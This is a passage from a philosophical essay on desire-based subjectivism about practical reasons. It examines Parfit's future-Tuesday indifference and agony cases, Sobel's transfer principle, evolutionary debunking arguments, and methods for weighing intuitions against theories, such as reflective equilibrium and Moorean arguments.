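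- It is easier to fit reasons into the natural world if their pull on us is the pull of our desires.

All four connect a person's present reasons to her present motivation, and a desire she will have in ten years doesn't motivate her now.

Sobel replies that the connection survives, because ideal deliberation would give her the present motive. This reasonably answers the arguments about explanation and motivation. It is less help to someone who wanted to build reasons out of forces already at work in a person, since the principle applies to people who have no such force. But Sobel doesn't rest his own subjectivism on arguments of this kind. He starts from matters of taste, such as a preference for flannel pyjamas over cotton ones, where he thinks it is fairly clear that the preference gives the person the reason. Cases of taste seem to favour counting future desires as well as present ones.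 If a woman is buying tomorrow's ice cream and knows that a new medicine will make chocolate taste foul to her by then, she has a reason to buy vanilla, however much she likes chocolate today.

Heathwood also thinks that even when someone is enjoying herself, her reason comes from a compound state, having an experience while wanting to have it, and not from the desire itself. He thinks this state is good whether or not she wants to be in it. Sobel answers that if two people have the same experience and only one of them wants it, only that one has a reason. Heathwood allows that nothing about the experience itself makes it worth wanting, so the desire alone seems to provide the reason. A subjectivist could also describe getting anything one wants as a compound state that is good in itself and still be a subjectivist.

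Another objection is that the transfer principle is itself objectivist, because it applies to people who don't care about their futures. Sobel answers that every subjectivist already accepts that some claims about reasons apply to people whether or not they care about them. If a person's desires give her reasons, they do so whether or not she wants them to. What she would want after ideal deliberation determines her reasons even if she has no interest in what that would be. He adds that the principle gives her no guidance until she cares about something, and doesn't tell her what to care about.

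Parfit suggested in conversation that a procedural rule may govern what goes into deliberation but not what comes out of it. Sobel replies with the rule that preferences must be transitive, so that anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk must prefer tea to milk. This rule restricts the outcome of deliberation, and everyone treats it as procedural. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a person with transitive preferences can be wholly indifferent to next week, which the transfer principle forbids. That principle requires everyone to care about their own later concerns in particular, and Parfit could fairly call this a substantive requirement.

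Sobel says that if the principle makes his theory objectivist, subjectivists should give up the name and keep the theory. All our reasons would still ultimately come from concerns that we have no reason to have. Parfit says that theories like this are "built on sand", but his own account of agony also starts from dislikes that we have no reason to have. If the theory counts as objectivist, I think Parfit's argument refutes subjectivism but leaves intact most of what attracted people to it.

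### Why stop at one person's lifetime?

Thomas Nagel suggested that we might relate a person's reasons to her present point of view, to her whole life, or to everybody. He thought that perhaps every good argument for moving from the present to the whole life would also support including everybody. If so, a subjectivist who says that the Tuesday man must care about his later self has no basis for saying that Caligula needn't care about his victims.

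Sobel replies that it depends on what an agent is. We ordinarily think that a person lasts through time, so Tuesday's concerns, unlike a stranger's, belong to the man choosing on Sunday. If each body instead housed a series of momentary creatures, each creature would have only its own present concerns to serve.

This is a good reason not to go beyond one person's life, but it doesn't show that we have to go that far. Shemmer points out that his birthday ten years from now will be his, but he needn't celebrate it today. Similarly, the man's reasons on Tuesday will be his, but that doesn't settle whether he should act on them on Sunday.

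If all of a person's concerns count because they are hers, her past concerns should count too. Suppose that at five she wanted to drive a fire truck at fifty, but she lost interest long ago. Now that she is fifty, she seems to have no reason to drive one. Sobel answers that the principle transfers only reasons that she will have, and doesn't settle which desires give reasons to begin with. A subjectivist could say that reasons ultimately come only from what R. M. Hare called now-for-now desires, which are desires to have something at the time one wants it. The five-year-old's desire was about a time forty-five years away, so on this view it never gave her a reason.

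Shemmer calls this restriction ad hoc and implausible, because most of what we want for its own sake lies in the future, such as dancing tonight or having chocolate ice cream for dessert. A subjectivist can account for these examples. The diner will want the ice cream when it arrives, so she will have a reason to eat it then, and that reason transfers to the moment when she orders. But this reply doesn't work for a mother who wants her children to be comfortable after her death. She will want nothing then, so no later reason of hers can transfer, and it is hard to see why she has a reason to write a will.

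The restriction does help, though, with another of Parfit's cases, in which a person's informed desires lead him to pursue his own future agony. Suppose he now wants, with a strength of 20, to undergo a pain of 9 next week. If present desires about the future count, his reasons are 20 for the agony and 9 against it, so he has most reason to pursue it. If only now-for-now desires count, his present desire for the agony gives him no reason, and he has most reason to avoid it. Sobel presents the restriction as compatible with his principle but doesn't commit himself to it. Without it, the principle guarantees that everyone has some reason to avoid future agony, which is all that Parfit's premise claims, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone has most reason to.

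Future desires can also be wicked. Imagine a kind woman who learns that an illness will turn her into a Caligula. The transfer principle seems to give her a reason to start collecting instruments of torture now. Sobel finds it difficult to deal with cases in which a person's present values oppose her later ones, and mostly sets them aside. He observes that Parfit can't use them to limit the principle, because Parfit thinks your own future agony gives you reasons whatever you now think of the person who will suffer it. That is a fair answer to Parfit, but other people can still use these cases against the principle. Shemmer has a milder example, a man who will lose his intellectual interests and devote himself to getting rich. The man doesn't disapprove of that life but can't see its attraction. Shemmer doubts that he must start working for his future wealth.

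Sobel also leaves open what to say about a desire that one may or may not develop, such as a desire to paint. A full version of the principle would have to cover such desires, and he calls his own statement a vague placeholder for something more detailed.

### Smith's appeal to coherence

Michael Smith wants the same verdict about agony, but he hopes to derive it from the idea of a coherent mind. Parfit had rejected his earlier suggestion, that ideal deliberation would remove the Tuesday man's arbitrary distinction between days. Smith, in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, gives a more ambitious argument. It runs roughly as follows:

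1. To be fully rational is to have, and fully exercise, a capacity to believe things for reasons and a capacity to fulfil one's desires, with the two fitting together as well as possible.
2. The two can conflict. In wishful thinking, for instance, someone's desires get in the way of her believing what the evidence supports.
3. They fit together fully only in someone who has a dominant desire not to interfere with the exercise of these capacities, now or later, in herself or in others, and to help ensure that people have them.
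4. Agony, unlike mere pain, always undermines the exercise of these capacities.
5. So anyone fully rational would want to avoid agony, including future agony.

Smith thinks something is desirable if we would want it when fully informed and rational, so on his view avoiding agony is desirable for everyone, including a man who doesn't now care about it.

Parfit's general answer to arguments of this type was that "anyone who was fully rational would want to avoid all future agony" is ambiguous. If it is about substantive rationality, objectivists can accept it, but subjectivists can't. It could instead be about procedural rationality, but Parfit thinks a person can be procedurally rational whatever she cares about, "except perhaps for the few desires without which we could not even be agents". Smith replies that Parfit confuses what subjectivists assume with what they can derive. Subjectivists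 can't start by requiring everyone to want to avoid agony, but they can start with coherence and discover that it requires this. Smith is right about that, and Parfit's exception leaves room for such a requirement.

Smith's derivation, which he only sketches, seems to explain the badness of agony in the wrong way. A patient under general anaesthetic can't weigh evidence or pursue her aims either, so if losing these capacities were what made agony bad, an hour of agony would be no worse than an hour of unconsciousness. The argument also doesn't cover smaller pains. A man who chose a headache of intensity 3 over one of intensity 2 because the worse one fell on a Tuesday might keep both capacities intact.

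Smith's argument would also prove more than the verdict about agony. The desires in step 3 concern other people's capacities as well as one's own, so a Caligula who tortured people would be incoherent. Sobel doubts that rational agents must converge on such desires. He says it would be surprising if making something ugly always involved a contradiction, and he thinks the same about immorality, which seems mean and selfish but not necessarily incoherent. Sobel's own transfer principle requires less, since it applies only to concerns that the agent herself will have.

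### The reasons that don't transfer

For the same reason, the principle can't give everyone a reason to be moral. Sobel's example is stealing the gloves and shoes of a homeless person on a very cold night. The victim will hate the cold, but the thief won't feel it. If the thief is going to feel guilty next week, he has a reason now to avoid that guilt. But if he will never feel guilty, and nothing else he cares about is at stake, subjectivism implies that he has no reason not to steal. Sobel regards this as the strongest objection to his view.

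Agony and morality therefore test subjectivism in quite different ways. Parfit's argument seemed promising because people are surer that we have reasons to avoid agony than that we have reasons to be moral. But the man who will be burnt will himself mind the pain, so a subjectivist can explain his reason to avoid it by changing her view about time. She can't explain the thief's reason without saying that other people's concerns give him reasons regardless of what he cares about, and few people would still call that subjectivism. Sobel concludes that objectivists need an argument more like the old one about morality to show that some reasons don't come from what we happen to favour.

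The principle also helps little with the other strange agents. The grass-counter never regrets her choice, so she won't later have a reason to have done something else. A coherent anorexic who will mind the pain of starving has some reason to avoid that pain, but no later self will mind her being dead. Sobel says that cases like the grass-counter need separate treatment and that his work is unfinished.

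### Principled or made to fit?

A reader could reasonably suspect that Sobel added the principle because he needed a particular answer about agony. David Enoch has made a similar accusation against subjectivists who count only informed desires. We check a watch's batteries because there is a correct time for the watch to show. Checking them would be pointless if the correct time were whatever the watch showed. Enoch thinks subjectivists likewise have no justification for correcting our desires unless there are already right answers for those desires to match.

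Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replied that informed desires respond to things as they really are. To find out which ice cream a person likes best, we can have her clean her palate between flavours without having any view about which flavour ought to win. Sobel added that anyone who wanted to rig the results would hardly appeal to the desires of an ideally informed person, since those desires are so difficult to know.

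This is a good defence of informing people, but it doesn't support the transfer principle, because the indifferent man already understands what his agony will be like and still doesn't care. Some support for the principle comes from the idea that a person lasts through time, but the birthday example shows that this isn't enough. The rest comes from ordinary judgments about prudence. Shemmer describes a young climber who leaps between rocks without a rope, knows that he could end up disabled, and doesn't care. Shemmer also mentions people who smoke or neglect their work at college. Many of us think that such people have reasons to behave differently, and we thought so before we heard of Parfit's man.

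Sobel notes that a principle covering only agony would answer Parfit, but he expects that any such principle would hold because of a more general one. This counts against the charge that he is fitting his theory to the case. But the general principle also gives the kind woman a reason to collect instruments of torture. He could exclude her by limiting the principle to dislikes of sensations, or to later concerns that the person doesn't now oppose, but each limit would need its own justification.

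Shemmer raises a further problem about how much weight future reasons should have. If they count for as much as present ones, nearly everyone is irrational, since hardly anyone treats them that way. People also differ in how much they care about the future, and we don't usually regard them as irrational for it. A uniform discount wouldn't change what the Tuesday man should do. Halving 9 and 3 gives 4.5 and 1.5, so he should still choose Wednesday. But if the weight could vary with what he now cares about, he could discount Tuesday's reasons so heavily that he would again have most reason to choose the 9. So the principle has to limit how far people may discount one day more than another.

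Shemmer prefers to stay a presentist. He thinks we often misjudge what we care about, especially when tempted or under pressure from friends. A twenty-year-old about to go on a road trip might therefore adopt a policy of giving great weight to his future reasons, and protect it as a constitution protects some laws, by requiring a two-thirds majority to change them. If his friends urge him to drive faster, he is justified in sticking to the policy even if he has hours to reconsider it.

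This is a plausible account of much ordinary prudence, and it allows the weight of future reasons to differ from person to person. But the Tuesday man isn't misjudging what he cares about. He doesn't mind on Sunday, so there is no hidden concern for the policy to protect, and on Shemmer's view he has no reason to choose the 3. Shemmer can accept this, because he thinks Parfit and Sobel are wrong to say that future agony always gives us present reasons. A subjectivist who is as sure as they are about agony will need something like the transfer principle. Such a subjectivist may reasonably find it easier to believe that the principle has exceptions nobody has yet worked out than that a man has no reason to avoid being burnt.

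## Whether the intuitions can be explained away

Sobel amends subjectivism so that it gives the verdict most people want about agony. A philosopher who keeps the simple theory and accepts its odd verdicts has to say why nearly everyone finds them incredible if they are true. She needs a debunking explanation, which explains why we have an intuition without assuming that it is true. Suppose a woman learns that a restaurant pays her friend to praise it. Her friend would praise the food whether or not it was good, so the praise no longer gives her any reason to think it is good, although it may be.

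A debunking explanation that undermined every judgment about reasons would also undermine the ones that make subjectivism attractive, such as the judgment that someone who prefers chocolate ice cream has a reason to choose it.

### Natural selection

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gave the best-known explanation of this kind. She grants that her evolutionary account is speculative and argues only about what follows if it is roughly right. She starts from judgments that people make in most cultures, such as that we have a reason to do what helps us survive, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we have a reason to shun people who deliberately do harm. She then reverses these judgments and argues that a creature that took danger as a reason to go ahead, or kinship as a reason to attack, would leave few descendants.

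Street thinks that people, like other animals, inherit simple tendencies to feel that something calls for a response, rather than opinions about reasons. A chimpanzee, for example, feels a pull towards helping another that has groomed it. Our considered judgments grew out of such tendencies, and we can reject some of the tendencies on reflection. But if they had been very different, our judgments would have been too. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that the situation called for killing another man's children, and the mothers might not hold it against them.

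Street's target is realism about value, which Parfit accepts. She asks how realists think natural selection is related to evaluative truths. If there is no relation, we could reach those truths only by luck, like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer. Reflection won't help, because we can only test some evaluative judgments against others, and the same forces shaped them all.

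Realists can reply that selection favoured ancestors who recognised the truth. Parfit suggested that human beings might owe their success to responding to reasons, as cheetahs owe theirs to speed. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a simpler one, that our judgments about reasons were selected because they prompted useful behaviour. Someone who feels that a fire calls for stepping back will step back and avoid being burnt. Like a reflex, this helps her survive whether or not there is any independent truth about what she has reason to do. Street thinks the simpler hypothesis is clearly better because it explains why we have the judgments without mentioning their truth.

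This extends easily to Parfit's agents. Ancestors who didn't mind the prospect of injury, or who ignored danger one day in seven, would have left fewer descendants than others. We would therefore be sure that future agony matters, on Tuesdays as on other days, whether or not it gives a reason to someone who doesn't care about it.

That extension explains why we care about our own future agony, but the intuition that troubles subjectivists is about a man who doesn't care about his. Our ancestors gained nothing from having views about the reasons of strangers who were indifferent to their own agony. Street's account suggests a way to fill this gap. If selection makes us feel that the circumstance itself calls for the response, it will seem to us that agony itself, rather than our aversion to it, gives us a reason to avoid it. We would then expect it to give everyone the same reason. This is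 plausible, but people would also generalise in this way if they had noticed something true about agony.

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, reduces Street's argument to two premises: realism together with our evolutionary history implies that we know nothing about value, and we do know something about value. It follows that realism is false. Street doesn't conclude that pain gives us no reasons. She thinks that breaking a bone is bad for us, and that it is bad because of our attitudes. Like Parfit's argument, hers is a reductio that relies on our confidence that we know some things about what matters. Kahane adds that finding an untrustworthy source for a belief removes our justification for it without showing that it is false. So evolution can at most remove our justification for thinking that the indifferent man has a reason to avoid his agony, without showing that he has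 none.

### Whether the judgment about pain survives

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think that evolutionary explanations discredit some moral beliefs but not others. As Kahane reports, they defend the principle that each person's good is equally important. Someone who lived by it would neglect her own children for strangers, so natural selection wouldn't have favoured believing it. They think people came to it through a general capacity for reasoning, which was useful for other purposes. They think the evolutionary explanation does discredit the belief that we may favour ourselves and our families, because selection would have produced that belief whether or not it was true.

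Their defence doesn't protect the judgment about agony. The principle requires us to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what anyone's good consists of. Kahane thinks that if evolution explains any evaluative belief, it explains the belief that pain is bad. The accounts of a good life most likely to survive this kind of explanation are strange ones, such as ascetic contemplation, or a Nietzschean devotion to beauty that might even revel in pain. De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest that if evolution can explain away every account, none is worse off than the others. Kahane answers with a cult whose members argue about why their leader is great. If they discover they believe in the leader's greatness only because someone brainwashed them, they shouldn't go back to arguing about the reasons for it.

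In the case of the coherent Caligula, then, this defence supports the claim that his victims' good matters as much as his own, but not the claim that being tortured is bad for them, and a critic needs both. It doesn't help the critic at all in the case of the agent who is indifferent to his own future agony.

Bramble (2017) defends the judgment about pain directly in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*. He distinguishes the belief that pain is bad from the hatred of pain. A creature that hates pain already has a strong motive to avoid it, so the belief would add little, and it might even do harm by making the creature attend to its own relief when its young needed help. A debunker should therefore say that the belief is a by-product of the hatred, and that selection favoured the hatred because it kept creatures away from injury.

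This assumes that injuries hurt, and Bramble asks why they do. Perhaps the earliest creatures hated pain but felt none when they were injured. Those in which injury happened to cause pain would have avoided injury better and left more descendants. If so, selection explains why injury is painful but not why creatures hated pain. A realist can say that they hated it because it was bad, and that even simple animals can't help noticing this or responding to it in some way.

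The story is possible, but Bramble gives no evidence that the hatred came first, and it is hard to see how pain could have arisen in creatures that injury didn't hurt. He also considers that the two might have evolved together, because hating one feeling that accompanies many dangers is more efficient than having a separate aversion to each. He concedes that this would debunk the belief. But he objects that if the feeling's only function were to be hated, any feeling would have done, whereas actual pain seems to deserve the hatred. Many things we want not to happen aren't aversive in anything like that way.

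This objection seems weak. The impression that pain deserves hatred is just what the debunker claims to explain. A useful alarm also has to interrupt whatever the creature is doing, and a mild dislike, such as we might have for a tune, wouldn't do that. There are also the patients Street mentions, who after certain drugs or operations say that they feel the same sensation as before but that it no longer bothers them. If the sensation deserved hatred, these patients would be failing to respond to something, and it's hard to believe that they are. (Bramble could doubt that the sensation really is the same.)

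Parfit couldn't use Bramble's defence, because he holds that we have no reason to dislike the sensations involved in pain. He needs to protect the claim that we have reason to avoid being in a state we will intensely dislike.

Street has a second argument, aimed at realism about pain. She first supposes that someone could be in pain without minding it, and imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a miracle drug and comes to enjoy the sensation. He may have good reason to let the leg heal, because he needs to walk, but it isn't plausible that the sensation gives him a reason to get rid of it. So realists will want to say that a sensation counts as pain only if the creature minds it. But then, Street says, the badness of pain depends on an evaluative attitude, which is what realists deny.

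Parfit accepts something close to this description of pain, which seems compatible with his realism. Earlier in the paper, Street explains that realists can let some truths depend on people's attitudes. Hitler was depraved partly because of what he valued, and realists insist only that his depravity doesn't depend on whether he or anyone else thinks he was depraved. Parfit can likewise say that there would be no agony without the dislike, but that agony gives us a reason to avoid it whether or not we think so. He claims that the indifferent man's dislike of agony on Tuesday gives him a reason on Sunday to avoid it, even though he has no attitude against it on Sunday. The argument about the broken leg doesn't address this claim, but the general evolutionary argument does, since planning to avoid injury is useful too.

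Kahane describes one more realist reply, by Knut Skarsaune. Skarsaune accepts that selection shaped our beliefs about pain for reasons other than their truth, but argues that if pain really is bad, selection gave us true beliefs anyway by making us think so. This helps only if we may assume that pain is bad while defending the belief that it is. That looks circular, but Kahane notes that we also can't defend our eyesight or arithmetic without relying on some of the beliefs they give us. Parfit made the same point with his clock. Evolution threatens our belief that agony is bad only if we aren't allowed to start from that belief, and in that case very few of our beliefs about value will survive.

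Parfit does, however, lose some of the reassurance he took from the thought that informed people would agree about what matters. Almost everyone agrees that agony matters, but if selection would have produced this agreement whatever the truth was, it is weak evidence that agony matters. A reader may still be sure that the indifferent man has a reason to avoid being burnt, but she can't use other people's agreement to become more confident.

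Evolution explains our reactions to some of the agents better than to others. People who valued their survival and punished those who harmed others would react much as we do to the anorexic and to Caligula. The verdict on the grass-counter is harder to explain, because we admire people who give their lives to chess or to pure mathematics, which do no more for survival. Parfit's criticism of people who care half as much about everything after the next twelve months is even harder to explain. Selection could plausibly have favoured a preference for what is near, since an animal that waited for a distant benefit might die first. If so, the judgment that all parts of our future matter equally goes against an evolved tendency, as impartial concern for other people does. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument might therefore protect this judgment, although the judgment too would be empty unless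 something, such as agony, was bad at every time.

### Debunking arguments and the question of what to do

Evolutionary arguments are still widely discussed, and *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon 2024) calls them a prominent challenge to moral realism. Some recent work suggests that even a complete answer to them would give realists less than they want. *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (Clarke-Doane 2026) discusses Timothy Williamson's reply to another argument in Street's 2006 paper. Street imagined communities that use the word "good" for different things, and claimed that nothing independent of everyone's attitudes shows whose use is better. Williamson replied that both communities might still be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's mind.

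Clarke-Doane agrees, and grants that we may know many such truths. But he thinks that knowing them leaves open what to do. Whatever property we call "what we ought to do", there is a rival property that favours different acts. Imagine a nation of Tuesday men who use the word "reason" in a sense that gives no weight to pain on future Tuesdays. They could know as much about their kind of reasons as we know about ours. A visitor who learned both languages would know she has a reason in our sense to choose the 3 on Wednesday, and a reason in their sense to choose the 9 on Tuesday. She would still have to decide which to follow. Telling her that she ought to follow ours wouldn't help, because in their sense she ought to follow theirs.

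This threatens the importance of the fact that agony gives people reasons, but it isn't a debunking explanation and gives us no grounds to doubt the fact itself. A subjectivist who thinks that claims about reasons state facts has the same problem, because the facts she describes will also have rivals. Clarke-Doane thinks the only philosophers who avoid the problem are those who, like Gibbard, take the question of what we ought to do to be the question of what to do. For Gibbard, the visitor who judges that the 3 is the thing to choose has thereby settled on choosing it.

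### What we know about real people

Another explanation, which doesn't depend on claims about prehistory, is that we form our reactions by dealing with real people, and the real people who most resemble these agents are ill, confused or dangerous. Even when the description of an agent rules out illness and false belief, our reaction may not adjust.

Gibbard's coherent anorexic is the clearest case. Real people with anorexia have an illness that can distort how they see their bodies, and starvation itself can affect thinking. Many who recover are glad that someone stepped in. When we say that Gibbard's anorexic has most reason to eat, we may be thinking of someone whose illness obscures her other aims, and a subjectivist would agree that such a person has most reason to eat. Gibbard's anorexic has no such hidden aims, but this is hard to keep in mind while imagining her.

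Our fear of real torturers and moral anger at them may likewise carry over to Caligula. Real torturers tend to have false beliefs about their victims and commitments that their cruelty violates, so we are usually right to think they are making some mistake. Someone who counts grass all day may remind us of a compulsive or lonely person. In asking for a fuller description of the grass-counter, Sobel is partly asking us to stop thinking of such people.

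Hardly any real person resembles the Tuesday man. If a friend told us about such a preference, we would probably suspect a superstition, such as a belief that nothing bad can really happen on a Tuesday. Parfit says that the man has no such belief, but we may not be able to accept this. We can check whether this suspicion explains our reaction by varying the example. We might also suspect a superstition in a man who insists on wearing green on Tuesdays for no further reason. But few people would call him deeply irrational, so oddness can't be enough to explain our reaction to the Tuesday man.

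Indy provides a better check. His choices depend on the calendar only as far as his moods do, but from the outside his habits look as strange as the Tuesday man's. Once we imagine him fully, as Chappell describes in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, he seems much less irrational. Imagining him this way doesn't make him any more like the people we know, but it does show us that he won't suffer. If our reaction to the Tuesday man came mainly from his resemblance to people who are ill or superstitious, we should have the same reaction to Indy, who could easily pass for ill. Instead it weakens once we see that he won't suffer, which suggests that we were reacting to the suffering.

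The explanation is also weak for Parfit's man who doesn't care about any future agony. He does resemble real people who are drunk, depressed, or putting off the dentist. But we think those people are making a mistake largely because they will suffer later and wish they had acted otherwise, and Parfit describes his man as someone who will too. So even if we are thinking of drunk people when we judge him, he really has the feature that makes us condemn them. A subjectivist could still say that we imagine the drunk person's sober self, who would have cared, and that Parfit's man has no such self before the pain starts. That is a real difference, but it is hard to believe that the whole intuition depends on it.

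Experiments could test the explanation more carefully than philosophers' introspection can. One group could read about the Tuesday man and another about Indy, in descriptions of the same length that differed only in whether he suffers on the day. Both groups would then say whether he has a reason to choose the 3, and separately whether he is ill, whether he has a false belief about Tuesdays, and whether he frightens them. If resemblance to ill or superstitious people explains the intuition, answers about reasons should follow answers about illness and false belief, and the two men should get about equally unfavourable verdicts. If suffering explains it, the verdicts on the two men should differ even among people who accept that the man they read about is healthy and well informed. The experiments should include people with no training in philosophy, since the readers Parfit and Chappell had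 in mind are unusually practised at taking stipulations seriously.

Even a strong effect of this kind wouldn't favour only subjectivists. Indy's calm resembles that of monks and very brave patients, and some of our willingness to call him rational may come from our admiration for them.

### When "no reason" means "no good reason"

Mark Schroeder's explanation concerns what we say more than what we feel. In *Slaves of the Passions* he defends a theory on which, roughly, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if the fact helps explain why doing it would promote something she wants. The theory implies that people have far more reasons than they would list. For example, your car contains iron and you need iron, so on this theory you have a reason to eat your car. Most people would say there is no reason at all to eat your car.

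Schroeder thinks that people who find his claim absurd are hearing a stronger one. We usually mention reasons to help someone decide, so there is rarely any point in mentioning one too weak to make a difference. If a person says that there is a reason to eat the car without saying more, his listeners will assume that he has a fairly good reason in mind. When they reply that there is no reason to eat it, they are denying that there is a fairly good one. In the same way, someone can look at a jar of mustard and say that there is nothing in the fridge. In support, Schroeder points out that the claim sounds much less absurd once we mention the iron in the car and admit that it gives us about as weak a reason as there can be.

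So when people say that an agent has no reason to do something, he may have a reason, just not a good one. The table shows how this applies to the strange agents.

| Agent | Verdict that sounds wrong | What Schroeder's point can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Grass-counter | She has a reason to count the grass | Why it sounds wrong, if the reason is slight |
| Coherent Caligula | He has a reason to torture | Why it sounds wrong, if the reason is slight |
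| Tuesday man | That the pain falls on a Tuesday gives him a reason to choose it | Why it sounds wrong, if the reason is slight |
| Agent indifferent to future agony | He has no reason to avoid the agony | Nothing |

The condition in the first three rows is a serious one. The simple desire-based theory implies that each of these agents has most reason to do the strange thing, and a slight reason usually isn't enough for that. If an ordinary hedonist's reasons match the scores, the date would have to be worth more than 6 points of pain before the Tuesday man had most reason to choose the 9 over the 3. People would bother to mention a reason that strong. Schroeder's account of weight lets him avoid this implication by saying that Caligula has some reason to torture and much weightier reasons not to. His point about conversation then explains why it sounds so bad to say that Caligula has some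 reason to torture. Street can't use that point in the same way, because she says that Caligula's reason is conclusive.

The last row shows why the explanation fails for the case on which Parfit relies most. The conversational effect makes "there is no reason" sound true when it is strictly false, because we hear it as the weaker claim that there is no good reason. But the simple theory implies that the indifferent man strictly has no reason at all, so the weaker claim would also be true. If we heard the weaker claim, it should sound right, but it sounds outrageous. Street faces the same difficulty with the drowning child whom someone could save without any sacrifice, because we are sure that there is a reason to save the child and we think it is a strong one.

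Schroeder needs a different answer for agents who seem to have too few reasons. He argues that some reasons belong to everyone because any desire at all would support them. That could explain why most people have a reason to avoid future agony, since agony gets in the way of nearly everything anyone might want to do. But Parfit's man is described as having no present aim that avoiding the agony would serve, so the argument wouldn't cover him unless Schroeder could show that nobody with any aims fits that description.

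## How to weigh an intuition against a theory

The debunking explanations weaken some of the intuitions about strange agents, but they do much less to weaken the conviction that the man who doesn't care about his future agony has a reason to avoid it. Someone attracted to the simple desire-based theory still has to give up either the theory or the conviction, and philosophers follow different rules for deciding which.

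### Adjusting principles and judgments to each other

Rawls described reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts from her considered judgments, which she makes when she is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for principles that would account for these judgments and extend to new cases. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she may revise either, and she continues until they fit. In the "wide" version, which Rawls preferred, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields, such as psychology. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete this process, and he held that even the firmest convictions are provisional.

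The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* treats accepting a theory's counterintuitive verdict as an ordinary use of the method of reflective equilibrium. So Parfit can follow the method and reject subjectivism, while Street can follow it and accept that a coherent Caligula has reason to torture. The method doesn't fix how firm a judgment must be before it outweighs a principle, and Peter Singer and Joseph Raz have complained that it is nearly empty for this sort of reason. T. M. Scanlon grants much of the complaint but points out that the method forbids privileging or excluding any class of judgments in advance. A subjectivist therefore can't refuse to consider intuitions about imaginary people, and Parfit can't refuse to consider giving up his intuition about agony.

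Scanlon also suggests that when careful people reach different conclusions, they should find out where they diverged and ask whose decision was better. Parfit and Sobel make the same judgment about agony but disagree about whether subjectivists may count later desires, so an argument about time could settle their disagreement. It would not settle Parfit's disagreement with Street, which is about the judgment itself.

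Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath object that if coherence were enough to justify a judgment, monstrous judgments could be justified. Someone could believe, calmly and confidently, that we are morally required to kill people at random. This would count as a considered judgment, and he could adjust his other beliefs until they fitted it. One reply is that few people would still hold such a view after considering every relevant argument. Scanlon's reply also covers anyone who would. He says we can accept that a person has searched conscientiously for equilibrium without accepting that his conclusions are justified. I find this convincing, though it means conceding that justification requires more than coherence.

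Kelly and McGrath's killer is much like the coherent Caligula, and their objection is harder for Street to answer than for Rawls. Rawls's method is a way of looking for justified beliefs, so its defenders can say that the killer followed it and got a bad result. On Street's definition of a reason, the killer's judgment about his own reasons is true if it fits his other judgments, so she can't say that it fits but is false.

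Reflective equilibrium also makes it easy to count the same support twice. To prevent this, Norman Daniels proposed an independence constraint: a background theory can support a principle only if the theory has some support besides the judgments that already favour the principle. For example, a subjectivist may argue that reasons of Parfit's kind can't exist in the natural world. This adds to her case only if she would find it plausible even if she weren't already drawn to subjectivism. Likewise, if Parfit's only ground for thinking that people can recognise truths about reasons is that they recognise the truth about agony, he can't use their ability to strengthen his claim about agony.

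### Being surer of the premise

Moore thought that one of Bertrand Russell's sceptical arguments rested on four assumptions. He replied that he was more certain that he knew he was holding a pencil than he was of any one of them. The Moorean rule generalises this reply. If we are surer of an ordinary claim than of the premises of an argument against it, we should keep the claim and conclude that the argument contains a mistake.

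McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, points out that a Moorean can reject an argument without finding its faulty premise. Suppose two friends add up a restaurant bill and get different totals. If they both know that one of them is much better at arithmetic, they can reasonably accept her total without finding the other's mistake. In the same way, someone who is sure that the indifferent man has a reason to avoid agony can reject the case for the simple theory without knowing which premise is false.

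But confidence can't be the whole story. If we should always side with the claim we feel surer of, then a man who is in denial about his debts should ignore his bank statements. McPherson thinks that confidence is only indirect evidence. It matters because sensible people tend to be more confident when their evidence is better, and he lists four other indirect signs to consider with it. He uses the list to compare ordinary Moorean claims with moral ones, but it applies to agony as well:

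| Sign of good evidence | "This is a pencil" | "The indifferent man has a reason to avoid his agony" |
|---|---|---|
| We are more confident of it than of the opposing view | Overwhelmingly | Most people, by a wide margin |
| Few people without philosophical training hold the opposing view | Almost none do | Probably few do |
| Accepting the opposing view would disrupt our other beliefs | Nearly all of them | Mainly beliefs about imaginary or imprudent people |
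| It fits our clearest examples of knowledge | It is one of them | Disputed, though Parfit compares it to mathematics |
| Nobody can easily debunk it | Nobody can | Evolution offers a plausible explanation |

The claim about agony does well on the first two signs and less well on the others. Accepting the simple theory would leave most of our everyday judgments about pain as they are, whereas a sceptic about the external world asks us to give up far more. McPherson concludes that Moorean arguments are considerably less promising in ethics than against such sceptics. I think the argument about agony is better than most moral ones, but Moore's success with the pencil shouldn't make us too confident in it.

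Kelly has also argued that when a judgment about a particular case conflicts with a general principle, we should keep the judgment. *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* argues against this and against the Moorean rule. Kelly's advice seems to have exceptions. In an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people read about a politically active woman and judged that she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They were wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Here we should keep the general principle because we can prove it, but nobody can prove subjectivism.

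### Keeping a simple theory

Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, argues that a theory can sometimes overrule an intuition without a proof. His example is the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose a woman looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. She believes on good grounds that it is three o'clock, and she happens to be right, but most people would say she doesn't know it. Cases like hers, which Edmund Gettier made famous in 1963, persuaded most philosophers to abandon the theory. By contrast, Weatherson notes, most people think it is wrong to punish an innocent person even when this would produce the most happiness, but few philosophers think this intuition refutes utilitarianism at once. He thinks ethicists usually have the better practice.

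He proposes four tests for a theory. It should

- agree with most of our intuitions about cases, especially the strong ones,
- have no unacceptable theoretical consequences,
- explain its subject in terms of things that matter elsewhere in our theories, and
- be simple.

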